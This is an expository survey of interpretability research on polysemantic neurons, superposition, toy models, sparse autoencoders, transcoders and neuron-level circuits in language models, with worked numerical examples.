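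Haider and colleagues' more useful finding is that different topics tend to produce different levels of activation in the same unit. For each topic, they defined a range of 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the unit's average activation. If sports news gives a unit an average activation of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the range for sport is 3 to 5. They then tried to make a model fail on one news topic while leaving the others intact. In GPT-2, setting half of the units to zero lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points on the chosen topic and by about 16 on the others. Setting the same units to zero only when their activations were within the topic's range lowered accuracy by 85 points on the chosen topic and by 6 on the others. In Llama-3.2-3B, both methods lowered accuracy on the chosen topic by 93 points, but accuracy on the other topics fell by 66 points with the first method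 and 48 with the second. The level of activation therefore carries some information about the topic, but in Llama the ranges were far from separating the topics.

Whether a neuron looks polysemantic thus depends partly on which of its activations a researcher examines. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) tested this on neurons in the language model Gemma 3 4B. They compared the neurons with the units of transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that imitate a layer while using only a few units at a time. An automated test measured how distinguishable each unit's activating examples were, with a neuron's positive and negative activations treated as separate units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder units at their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples were sampled from the whole range. The curve detectors in InceptionV1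 showed the same pattern.

Polysemantic neurons are clearly common, since researchers keep finding them when they look in realistic networks. But we can't get a percentage from these studies, because each counts something different.

### Five criteria for "monosemantic"

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the trouble is the word "monosemantic" itself, which researchers use in several senses. They call a unit monosemantic if it is active for a coherent set of inputs, if it reliably detects a particular concept, if a short description fits its behaviour, if it plays a single causal role, or if nobody can split it into smaller components. The paper points out that a unit can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

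Neuron 543 in a small Gemma model responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, which are hardly a coherent set of inputs. Yet its automatic description scores 0.93, so it easily meets the criterion of having a description that fits. *DUNE* (2026), which describes a method for splitting neurons into subunits with more specific meanings, splits this one into 24. That number means little by itself, since a neuron with a description score of only 0.64 also has 24 subunits. But the subunits that the study describes have narrower patterns than the neuron as a whole, so the method does seem to find real structure.

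Conversely, a part can respond to a coherent set of inputs before anyone has a short description of it, as high-low frequency detectors did. Two neurons that are active for the same inputs can also do different things. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active at full stops. It might make the model capitalize the next word or help it count sentences, and a researcher who knew only when the neuron was active couldn't tell which.

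*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that some of the criteria provide inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, while others describe what makes a unit easy for people to understand. It defines a unit as monosemantic if the unit corresponds to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation and splitting it further does not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

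The case for giving the other criteria less weight is strong. Whether a unit has a short description depends on people's vocabulary, and the network's computation would be the same if that vocabulary were different. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about descriptions that predict activations. If a description predicts a unit's activations on new inputs better than an uninformative guess does, the description is useful, but this doesn't show how many concepts the unit responds to, because the test doesn't list the alternatives. A description that covers only the more common of two meanings can still predict well.

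The two remaining conditions are hard to apply. Every neuron literally corresponds to a single causally relevant variable, its own activation. Suppose a cat face and a car front both give the InceptionV1 neuron an activation of 7. Replacing one value with the other changes nothing, so swapping this activation alone can't show that the neuron has two functions. Requiring a single causally relevant variable excludes some neurons only if the variables come from an explanation of what the network computes. "Cat face" and "car front" are separate variables in such an explanation if later layers treat them differently. Later layers can do this only by combining this neuron's activation with those of other neurons.

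The second condition makes whether a neuron is monosemantic depend on the level of detail of the explanation. Suppose a neuron responds to every kind of dog. Splitting it into one unit for each breed adds nothing to an explanation of how the network tells dogs from cars, but might help a lot in explaining how it tells spaniels from terriers. If it does help, the neuron is monosemantic for the first explanation but not for the second. Experiments can settle the question once a researcher has stated the level of detail, so the notion isn't arbitrary, but a claim that a neuron is monosemantic is incomplete without that level.

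Accepting the two conditions changes how much existing results prove. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026), for instance, calls a unit monosemantic if its activation reliably corresponds to a specific pattern of meaning. Across 40 combinations of data, model and auxiliary network, it finds a correlation of 0.71 between monosemanticity and a measure of how stable the units are. This finding is about reliable detection and doesn't show whether the more stable units also correspond to single causal variables. Most counts of polysemantic neurons have the same limitation, because they are based on which inputs activate a neuron and not on what the network does with the activation.

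### Two attention heads

Attention heads can be polysemantic too. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) presents a tool for examining what a head does across a wide range of text, and applies it to Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model from Anthropic. Two case studies each examine a head that earlier work had described as having a narrow function. One turned out to have several functions, while the other may have a single function broader than its label.

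Researchers knew the "line-width head" for computing the length of the current line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found two other behaviours. The model's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". It also attends between the pieces of long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". These three behaviours covered most of the examples the team looked at.

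Behaviours that look different to a person may be computed in the same way by the head. To check, Luger and colleagues collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for pairs of tokens where its output was large, and used principal component analysis to find the few directions along which these vectors vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets of vectors. The researchers use this analysis only to suggest hypotheses, because the directions with the most variation need not be the ones that affect what the head does.

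Joining the pieces of a year and joining the pieces of a word appear to be different functions. The clusters are evidence for this, and so is a further experiment. When Luger and colleagues tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The tokenizer splits 1987 in the same way as 1986, so a head that joined whatever the tokenizer had split should have attended strongly for both. The label "years" doesn't explain the cutoff at 1986 either, so a function's label can be wrong even after someone has separated it from the head's other functions.

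Luger and colleagues propose a more direct test, which nobody had yet carried out on this head. A researcher would construct three heads, each with only one of the behaviours, and check whether together they reproduce the original head's output. This would bear on the condition about splitting, because it would show whether three simpler parts explain the head better than one.

The "answer-selection head" is named for helping the model choose answers to multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the examples of ordinary text that activated it most. The head was also active when the model classified a text's sentiment and when it followed a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the head seemed to find content that the model had already marked as relevant and copy it to the position where the model was about to use it. Its queries, keys and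 outputs formed one continuous cloud, without clusters.

The same general description might still cover several functions, because the features active in a multiple-choice question were entirely different from those active in sentiment classification. Luger and colleagues therefore examined how the head's key weights transform these features. In the residual stream, the feature for "correct answer" is nearly at right angles to features that mark relevant content in other contexts. After the key weights transform them, these features lie close together. When they repeated the analysis for year features in the line-width head, the neighbouring features were all about years.

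This is evidence that the answer-selection head treats different kinds of relevant content as one variable. It suggests that the head has a single function and "answer selection" was too narrow a label for it, much as "golden retriever" is too narrow a label for floppy ears. Luger and colleagues call this their best guess but aren't fully convinced. They had examined only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" is too vague to determine which inputs would refute the hypothesis. The sleekness hypothesis was easier to test because it predicted that the neuron would respond to snakes.

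An attention head with several functions can write their results in different directions, so later layers can distinguish them from that head's output alone. For example, it could write the result for a year in one direction and the result for a line break in another. Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head does this. Unlike a head, a neuron always adds a multiple of the same outgoing vector, so if it responds to both cat faces and car fronts, later layers need other neurons' activations to distinguish the two.

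## Superposition, or more features than neurons

According to the superposition hypothesis, so many neurons in trained networks are polysemantic mainly because the networks routinely fit more features into a layer than it has dimensions, using directions that are not all at right angles. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea to studies of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. One such study found that the vector for a word with several senses is roughly a sum of the vectors for those senses, weighted by how common each sense is. Olah and colleagues later proposed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons.

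Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the first clear demonstration in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen, so they could check exactly how each network represented those features.

### Features as directions

The hypothesis relies on the linear representation assumption, which is that each feature has its own direction in a layer's activation space. The layer's activations are then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. If feature i has the value x_i and the direction W_i, the activations are

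h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + x_nW_n

The assumption covers only the step from features to activations. A feature, such as the presence of a dog, can still depend on the pixels in a very complicated way. Elhage and colleagues argue that directions are a natural format for a network because each neuron starts by computing a weighted sum of its inputs, which lets a neuron in the next layer pick out a feature in one step.

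Some concepts don't fit the assumption that every feature is a direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions. But superposition requires only that many features are directions, not that all of them are.

A layer with m dimensions can have at most m directions that are all at right angles to one another. If it represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, so a reading along one also picks up part of the others, which is called interference. Many more directions fit if they can overlap slightly, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

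People sometimes overstate how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats an estimate that 100 dimensions can easily hold 100,000 directions at angles of 88 to 92 degrees. A standard bound in the survey by Shi and colleagues rules this out. Among d directions in m dimensions, some pair must have an overlap of at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). Here that is 0.10, so the angle between the pair is at most about 84 degrees or at least about 96 degrees. The bound allows much smaller overlaps in layers with thousands of dimensions.

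The number of features active at once also matters, because their interference adds up. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes representing a feature from making it readable with a single weighted sum. It finds that a layer can do both for exponentially many features if only a few are active on any input. The number of dimensions required grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once.

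### The toy model

In the main experiment, the input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. Multiplying h by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with each direction. The bias b then adds a constant to each result, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes the squared error Σ I_i(x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i.

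Elhage and colleagues trained a small network with a ReLU to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were never zero, the network represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not represent the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never represented more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

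A smaller case shows why both rarity and the ReLU matter. Shi and colleagues consider two features that each equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores them in one dimension as h = x₁ − x₂ and reads them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This is exact unless both features are active, in which case h and both outputs are zero. The expected squared error is 2p². If the network uses the dimension for only one feature and always outputs zero for the other, the error is p. Sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is fifty times smaller. Without the ReLU, the best linear readout of h accounts for only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

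### Five features arranged as a pentagon

Suppose five features, A to E, have directions of length 1 at angles of 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for all other pairs. The table gives the reading along each direction, and the output after adding a bias of −0.31 and applying the ReLU.

| Feature | Reading, A active | Output, A active | Reading, A and C active | Output, A and C active |
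|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| B | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| C | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| D | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| E | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When only A is active, the ReLU removes the negative interference and the bias removes the positive interference. The output for A is then 0.69 instead of 1, but lengthening the directions can correct this. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, the output is 1 when A is 1, but it is still too low when A is below 1. Training produced the same kind of adjustment in Elhage and colleagues' networks.

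When A and C are both active, both disappear from the output, and B appears even though it is inactive. When the active features are neighbours, such as A and B, the outputs are exactly right, because each adds 0.31 to the other's reading and the bias subtracts it. It therefore helps to put features that often occur together side by side. In the trained networks, such features were at right angles where there was room and side by side where there wasn't, while features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

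The pentagon is a good solution only because the inputs it handles badly, those with two or more active features, are rare. If each of the five features is independently active 1% of the time, the probability of such an input is 1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴, or about 0.1%. If each were active 50% of the time, the probability would be 81%.

The pentagon also shows how superposition makes individual units hard to interpret. The first coordinate of h is 1.00 when A is active, 0.31 for B or E, and −0.81 for C or D, so it responds to all five features. Choosing other axes hardly helps, because no two of the five directions are opposite. An axis can therefore be at right angles to at most one of them, so every coordinate responds to at least four features.

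These coordinates aren't neurons, because h has no non-linear function of its own. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks in which 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The straightforward method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so the network could handle only 20 features without sharing neurons. When features were active at least 30% of the time, each neuron served one feature. As features became rarer, a few neurons began to serve several features, and eventually all of them did. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron would look monosemantic at its strongest activations and polysemantic at weaker ones, as many neurons in real networks do.

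Later work showed that a low loss isn't enough to establish this kind of sharing. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and it did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. According to Shi and colleagues, a 2026 study found that the task had accidentally mixed the features together, and that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Another 2026 study got real sharing on the corrected task, but only after replacing the squared error with a higher power of the error. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron helped compute ten to twelve features. Whether neurons share features therefore depends on both how rare the features are and how training penalizes errors.

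### Polysemanticity without superposition, and the reverse

Researchers observe polysemanticity in single neurons, whereas superposition is a hypothesis about a whole layer. Testing that hypothesis requires at least estimating what the features are.

Neurons can be polysemantic even when a layer has no more features than neurons. Suppose feature A raises the activations of two neurons by 0.71 each, while an unrelated feature B raises the first by 0.71 and lowers the second by 0.71. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions are at right angles, since 0.71 × 0.71 − 0.71 × 0.71 = 0. This arrangement is the same as one neuron per feature, rotated by 45 degrees. The next layer can recover A by adding the two changes and B by subtracting the second from the first, with no interference between the features.

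Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. A transformer's residual stream has no neurons, but it can represent more features than it has dimensions. In a layer of neurons, superposition forces some features to share a neuron, but the neuron is polysemantic only if those features are unrelated. Suppose one neuron responds to labradors and terriers and another to terriers and poodles. The two neurons represent three breeds, so the breeds are in superposition, but neither neuron is polysemantic because both respond only to dogs.

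### Where polysemantic neurons come from

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, ask which features should share dimensions if a network has too few. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension it gets:

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. In the pentagon, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 0.4, and the five capacities add up to the two available dimensions. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions, so capacity given to one feature is unavailable to the others. In the best allocation, a little extra capacity would reduce the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets a full dimension if extra capacity would still reduce the loss by more than that amount, and none if it would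 reduce the loss by less.

Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that approximates a weighted sum of squared features. How many features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, which is high when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally large. At a kurtosis of 3 or less, no features share. A feature that is zero 99% of the time, and otherwise equally likely to be a fixed positive number or its negative, has a kurtosis of 100. Features like this share dimensions if their importance is between about 2% and 100% of the level at which a feature gets a full dimension. This theory supports the superposition hypothesis by explaining when sharing dimensions reduces the loss.

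Incidental polysemanticity is a rival explanation because it can occur without a shortage of neurons. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random initial weights can leave several features closest to the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activations can then keep them there. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron on average, even though at least 900 neurons would have no feature.

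The two accounts make different predictions. If a shortage of neurons is the cause, sharing should stop once a layer has enough neurons for every feature. If chance is the cause, sharing should decline gradually as the layer widens. Chance pairings should also change when researchers retrain the network from different random weights, whereas superposition tends to group features according to how often they occur together. Shi and colleagues say that nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes in a large trained network.

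### Evidence from language models

Elhage and colleagues compared their toy networks with real ones. In InceptionV1, for example, polysemantic neurons are more common in the later layers. The features there are more specific and therefore probably rarer, so the theory predicts more sharing of neurons. The match is suggestive, but nobody had measured how rare the features were, and the researchers warned that it was very unclear which of their results would generalize.

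In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by training classifiers to detect over 100 properties of text from only a few neurons in the Pythia language models, as Shi and colleagues report. In early layers, single neurons responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, adding the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations they tested. Superposition predicts this, since the unrelated phrases differ from neuron to neuron and rarely activate all three. But the study didn't try to show that a layer had more features than neurons, and the three neurons might instead have been detecting finer properties that the compound combines.

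Features are easier to count at a language model's output, where Yizhou Liu and colleagues (2025) treat each token in the vocabulary as a feature. GPT-2 XL has 50,257 tokens but only 1,600 dimensions in its residual stream, so the directions it uses to score tokens can't all be at right angles. In their toy model, when overlaps are widespread, the loss from interference falls in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. Across several open language models, they found that the loss fell roughly as 1/m^0.91. This is close to the toy model's 1/m, although other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. The result also covers only the model's final step, not the earlier layers.

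For those layers, much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. *Representational Capacity* (2026) calls the autoencoder results direct evidence of superposition, because one study extracted millions of interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions. But researchers choose the size of the dictionary in advance, and several of its directions may describe the same feature. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting positions scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests. Even if all the directions are real features, having more features than dimensions shows only that some of them overlap. It doesn't show that they are nearly at right angles, as *Representational Capacity* infers.

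A sceptic can therefore accept that language models contain many interpretable directions and still doubt the detailed toy theory. The toy networks start with a fixed list of features, which are usually independent and equally rare. Finding interpretable directions in a language model doesn't show that it has such a list, or that training arranges its features to limit interference. The arrangements also depend on the data, and some toy networks produce clusters and circles when features are correlated. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were partly specific to their toy model.

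Researchers disagree about how well established superposition is. Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) says only that the toy models show it happening in at least some situations, while *Understanding AI from the Inside* says it is still a hypothesis for large language models. The general claim that language models represent more features than they have dimensions is plausible, and it is hard to avoid at the output. There is much less evidence that their inner layers follow the toy models' rules about which features share dimensions and how.

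### From "this neuron" to "this direction"

The hypothesis let researchers say that a direction is the network's representation of dogs, instead of saying that a neuron is its dog detector. This claim allows for concept neurons but doesn't require them. The poodle that left the dog neuron inactive doesn't refute it, because other neurons could still produce a high value along the dog direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* goes further, saying that superposition makes it effectively impossible to match particular neurons to particular features. That is too strong as a general rule, since some of the toy networks had both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons in the same layer.

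The new claim also has a problem, because under superposition the value along a direction can't be strictly the same as the feature's value. In the pentagon, the reading along A's direction is 0.31 when only B is active and 0.19 when A and C are active. Because the reading is higher in the case without A, no threshold on it can classify both cases correctly. The value along a direction is still a good approximation of the feature's value as long as few features are active at once.

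Interference also affects the weights between features. In the pentagon, WᵀW connects A to B with a weight of 0.31, although nothing in the task links them. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such weights a central obstacle to explaining a whole network rather than its behaviour on one input. A researcher who has found the right directions must still work out which connections between them matter.

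The neuron also remains part of the theory. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network in superposition approximates a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. Their working definition of a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. The definition also gives no way to find the feature directions in an actual network. Because the larger network is hypothetical, researchers have to estimate the directions from the smaller network's activations.

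## Features as the new units, and renewed evidence for neurons

Researchers usually estimate feature directions from a network's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions. From 2023, many researchers took the entries in these dictionaries, rather than neurons, to be the units with one meaning each. The entries soon proved to have much the same problems as neurons, and in 2026 experiments on language models gave researchers new reasons to work with neurons.

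### How a sparse autoencoder works

The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, reads the layer's activations x and computes one activation for each entry in the dictionary:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

The weights e_i and the bias b_i determine when entry i is active. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each activation by that entry's direction d_i and adds up the results, plus a constant c:

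x′ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_nd_n + c

Researchers usually call an entry a feature. "Learned feature" is safer, since it may not match anything the network itself represents. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize

‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the sum fails to reproduce. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many learned features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. The directions are fixed at length 1 because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the directions.

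Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) equal both 3A + 4B and 5C. The penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours C alone. The procedure does not use meaning, or what later layers do with the activations. Researchers hope that the network's own features are sparse, so that the sparsest description will recover them.

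### The claim of one meaning per feature

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the best-known case for treating features rather than neurons as the units, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder on 8 billion samples of activations from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and obtained 4,096 learned features. They argued that these were much more monosemantic than the neurons.

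One learned feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98% for strong activations and 25% for the weakest. No neuron responded similarly. The neuron that tracked the feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the feature's direction gives sizeable weights to 27 neurons. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. Since the autoencoder had no access to the model's output, this is good evidence that the model uses the direction.

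To find out whether such examples were typical, one member of the team rated 162 learned features and neurons without knowing which were which. On a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable, the median score was 12 for learned features and 0 for neurons, and a 0 meant the rater couldn't guess what the neuron stood for. Ratings from a single team member are weak evidence, but an automated test gave a similar result. A language model read a description of a unit, then had to pick out the tokens that the unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for learned features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

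Bricken and colleagues didn't claim that their features were perfectly monosemantic, and suspected that weak activations had other meanings. The features also didn't account for everything the layer did. When the team replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model lost 21% of the layer's usual benefit to prediction. Still, they conjectured that an ideal set of "true features" exists, which an autoencoder would find if its dictionary were large enough.

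### Splitting and absorption

The first difficulty was feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one learned feature with several more specific ones. With 512 entries, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. With 4,096 entries they found three, which responded mostly to letters, to digits, and to strings that decode into ordinary text. With 16,384 entries they found many more.

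A split can follow a real distinction in the network. The model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so another digit can't follow a single-digit token, and the digit feature lowers the scores of digits to match. So splitting doesn't prove that the features are artefacts. But it leaves no single answer to which unit is the base64 detector, and whether the broad feature counts as monosemantic depends on the level of detail a researcher chooses.

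Absorption is more damaging because it makes a learned feature's label wrong on inputs that nobody would think to check. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned feature in the language model Gemma 2 2B that seems to detect tokens starting with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short", where a learned feature for that word is active instead.

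The sparsity penalty explains why. In the two-neuron example, A is the direction for "starts with S" and B is the direction for everything else about the word "short". Every occurrence of "short" involves both, so the autoencoder can lower the penalty while still reconstructing the input perfectly by learning C, which combines them, and leaving A inactive. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the learned feature for the general one stopped responding whenever the specific one was present.

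They also checked that the model relies on the absorbed part. When the model had to name the first letter of "short", removing the "short" feature impaired its performance far more than removing any other feature. After they deleted the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, removing the feature had almost no effect. So the "short" feature was supplying the information about the first letter, although its label doesn't indicate this.

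The "starts with S" feature does not activate on "short", just as the dog neuron did not activate on the poodle, even though the concept is present and the network handles it correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred autoencoders they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure counts only clear cases in which one other feature takes over completely, so it probably understates the problem.

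### No single right dictionary

If there were a set of true features, dictionaries of increasing size should converge on it. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test whether a dictionary of learned features was complete, researchers added features one at a time from a dictionary of 1,536 entries to one of 768, both trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Features that closely resembled one already there tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then counted the same information twice. Features without a close counterpart tended to improve it, which showed that the smaller dictionary had been missing information. One of these missing features responded to the phrase "make sure".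 The same pattern appeared at each increase in dictionary size up to 12,288 entries.

Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their entries are less likely to be atomic. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries, to test whether each was a sum of a few simpler ones. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a direction's parts picked the right direction from five options 73% of the time. The sparsity penalty may again be the reason, because it favours having fewer features active at once. Six learned features are enough to describe pictures with three colours and three shapes, but learning nine features such as "blue square" reduces the number active for each picture from two to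 one.

These decompositions accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein is missing from the list of parts. A network might also need a unit for Einstein even if that unit's direction is a sum of others. The result is still strong evidence against the conjecture, because small dictionaries leave out features, large ones add compounds, and Leask and colleagues found no size that avoids both problems. They recommend choosing a size to suit the task.

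The average score for a sparse autoencoder's dictionary can hide how much its worst features matter. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* measures each feature's share of the total activation on an input. Across hundreds of autoencoders, the features with the largest shares were systematically harder to interpret and more often had near-duplicates. In dictionaries with thousands of features, the ten most frequently active features typically supplied 7.8% of the activation, and in some cases over 30%.

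### Circuits made of neurons

A circuit is a set of units and connections that carries out one of a network's behaviours. Researchers had largely given up building circuits from neurons because these circuits seemed to need far more units than circuits built from learned features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that two choices of method had caused most of the difference.

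The first concerns what researchers counted as neurons. Earlier comparisons used the output of a feedforward layer, after the outgoing weights have mixed the neurons' contributions together. As in the residual stream, there is no special reason for the coordinates of that output to be meaningful. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the mixing, where each number belongs to one neuron, and this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

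The second concerns how to choose the units. Ablating every neuron in turn is slow, so researchers estimate each one's effect from two inputs that call for different answers:

score = (activation on the first input − activation on the second) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the neuron's activation changes. The standard method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs, which is slow and, in deep networks, noisy. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which replaces each non-linear operation with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input, for instance by holding the attention weights fixed. RelP then needs only one calculation. They used the simplified network only to choose the neurons and ran the tests on the original network.

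They compared the methods on subject-verb agreement, using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and after "The secretary near the cars" the reverse. For each of four sentence patterns, they chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. If m is the model's preference for the correct verb, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the whole model − m with everything ablated)

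If the correct verb scores 4 points above the incorrect one in the whole model, 0 points above it in the fully ablated model and 3.6 points above it with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.9. The reverse test ablates only the circuit, which should reduce the gap to 0. Circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfect on both tests, and about 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. Circuits made of the same number of learned features did no better.

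This is a narrow task, with sentences built from templates and a choice between two verb forms. The connections were also much less sparse than the neurons. A circuit that specified which neurons influence which others needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

A second task, naming the capital of the state containing Dallas, required two steps of reasoning, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Earlier work on a different model had found learned features for these steps. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores on this question, picked out 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. This changed the model's answer in the expected way for every group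 except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of another state.

Choosing 23 neurons by their descriptions guaranteed a tidy diagram and left 234 unexplained. The interventions are better evidence, because neurons with accurate descriptions might still not have had the expected effects. In the most striking result, changing the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 questions of this kind. Huang and colleagues had found no such neuron in GPT-2 XL, but they had started from labels, whereas Arora and colleagues selected theirs by its estimated effect.

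### Transcoder features that match neurons

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to imitate feedforward layers. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder, decoder and sparsity penalty as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce a layer's output from the layer's input, whereas an autoencoder reproduces the activations it was given. Because the transcoder can stand in for the layer, the direct influence of one learned feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder weights. The dot product is fixed, so it describes the connection between the two features for every input.

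Shabalin and Piotrowski asked what transcoders find beyond the model's own neurons. They call a learned feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder weights and its direction both closely match those of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In 13 published transcoders for models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but typically accounted for about half or more of all activations in late layers. They were rare in early layers.

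They then trained pairs of transcoders on one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, varying only the random starting weights within each pair, and counted the features that both transcoders learned.

| Entries in the dictionary | Found in both runs | Of these, neuron features | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 48% |

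In the smallest dictionary, 94% of neuron features reappeared in the second run, compared with roughly 9% of the other features. Many of these other features had barely changed from their random starting weights, which would explain why they differed between runs.

A further test compared the transcoder's Jacobian with that of the layer itself. A Jacobian shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The similarity between the two was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Neuron features alone gave the same similarity, while all the other features together gave only 0.05. Neuron features also affected behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the neuron features that match a known set of arithmetic neurons lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

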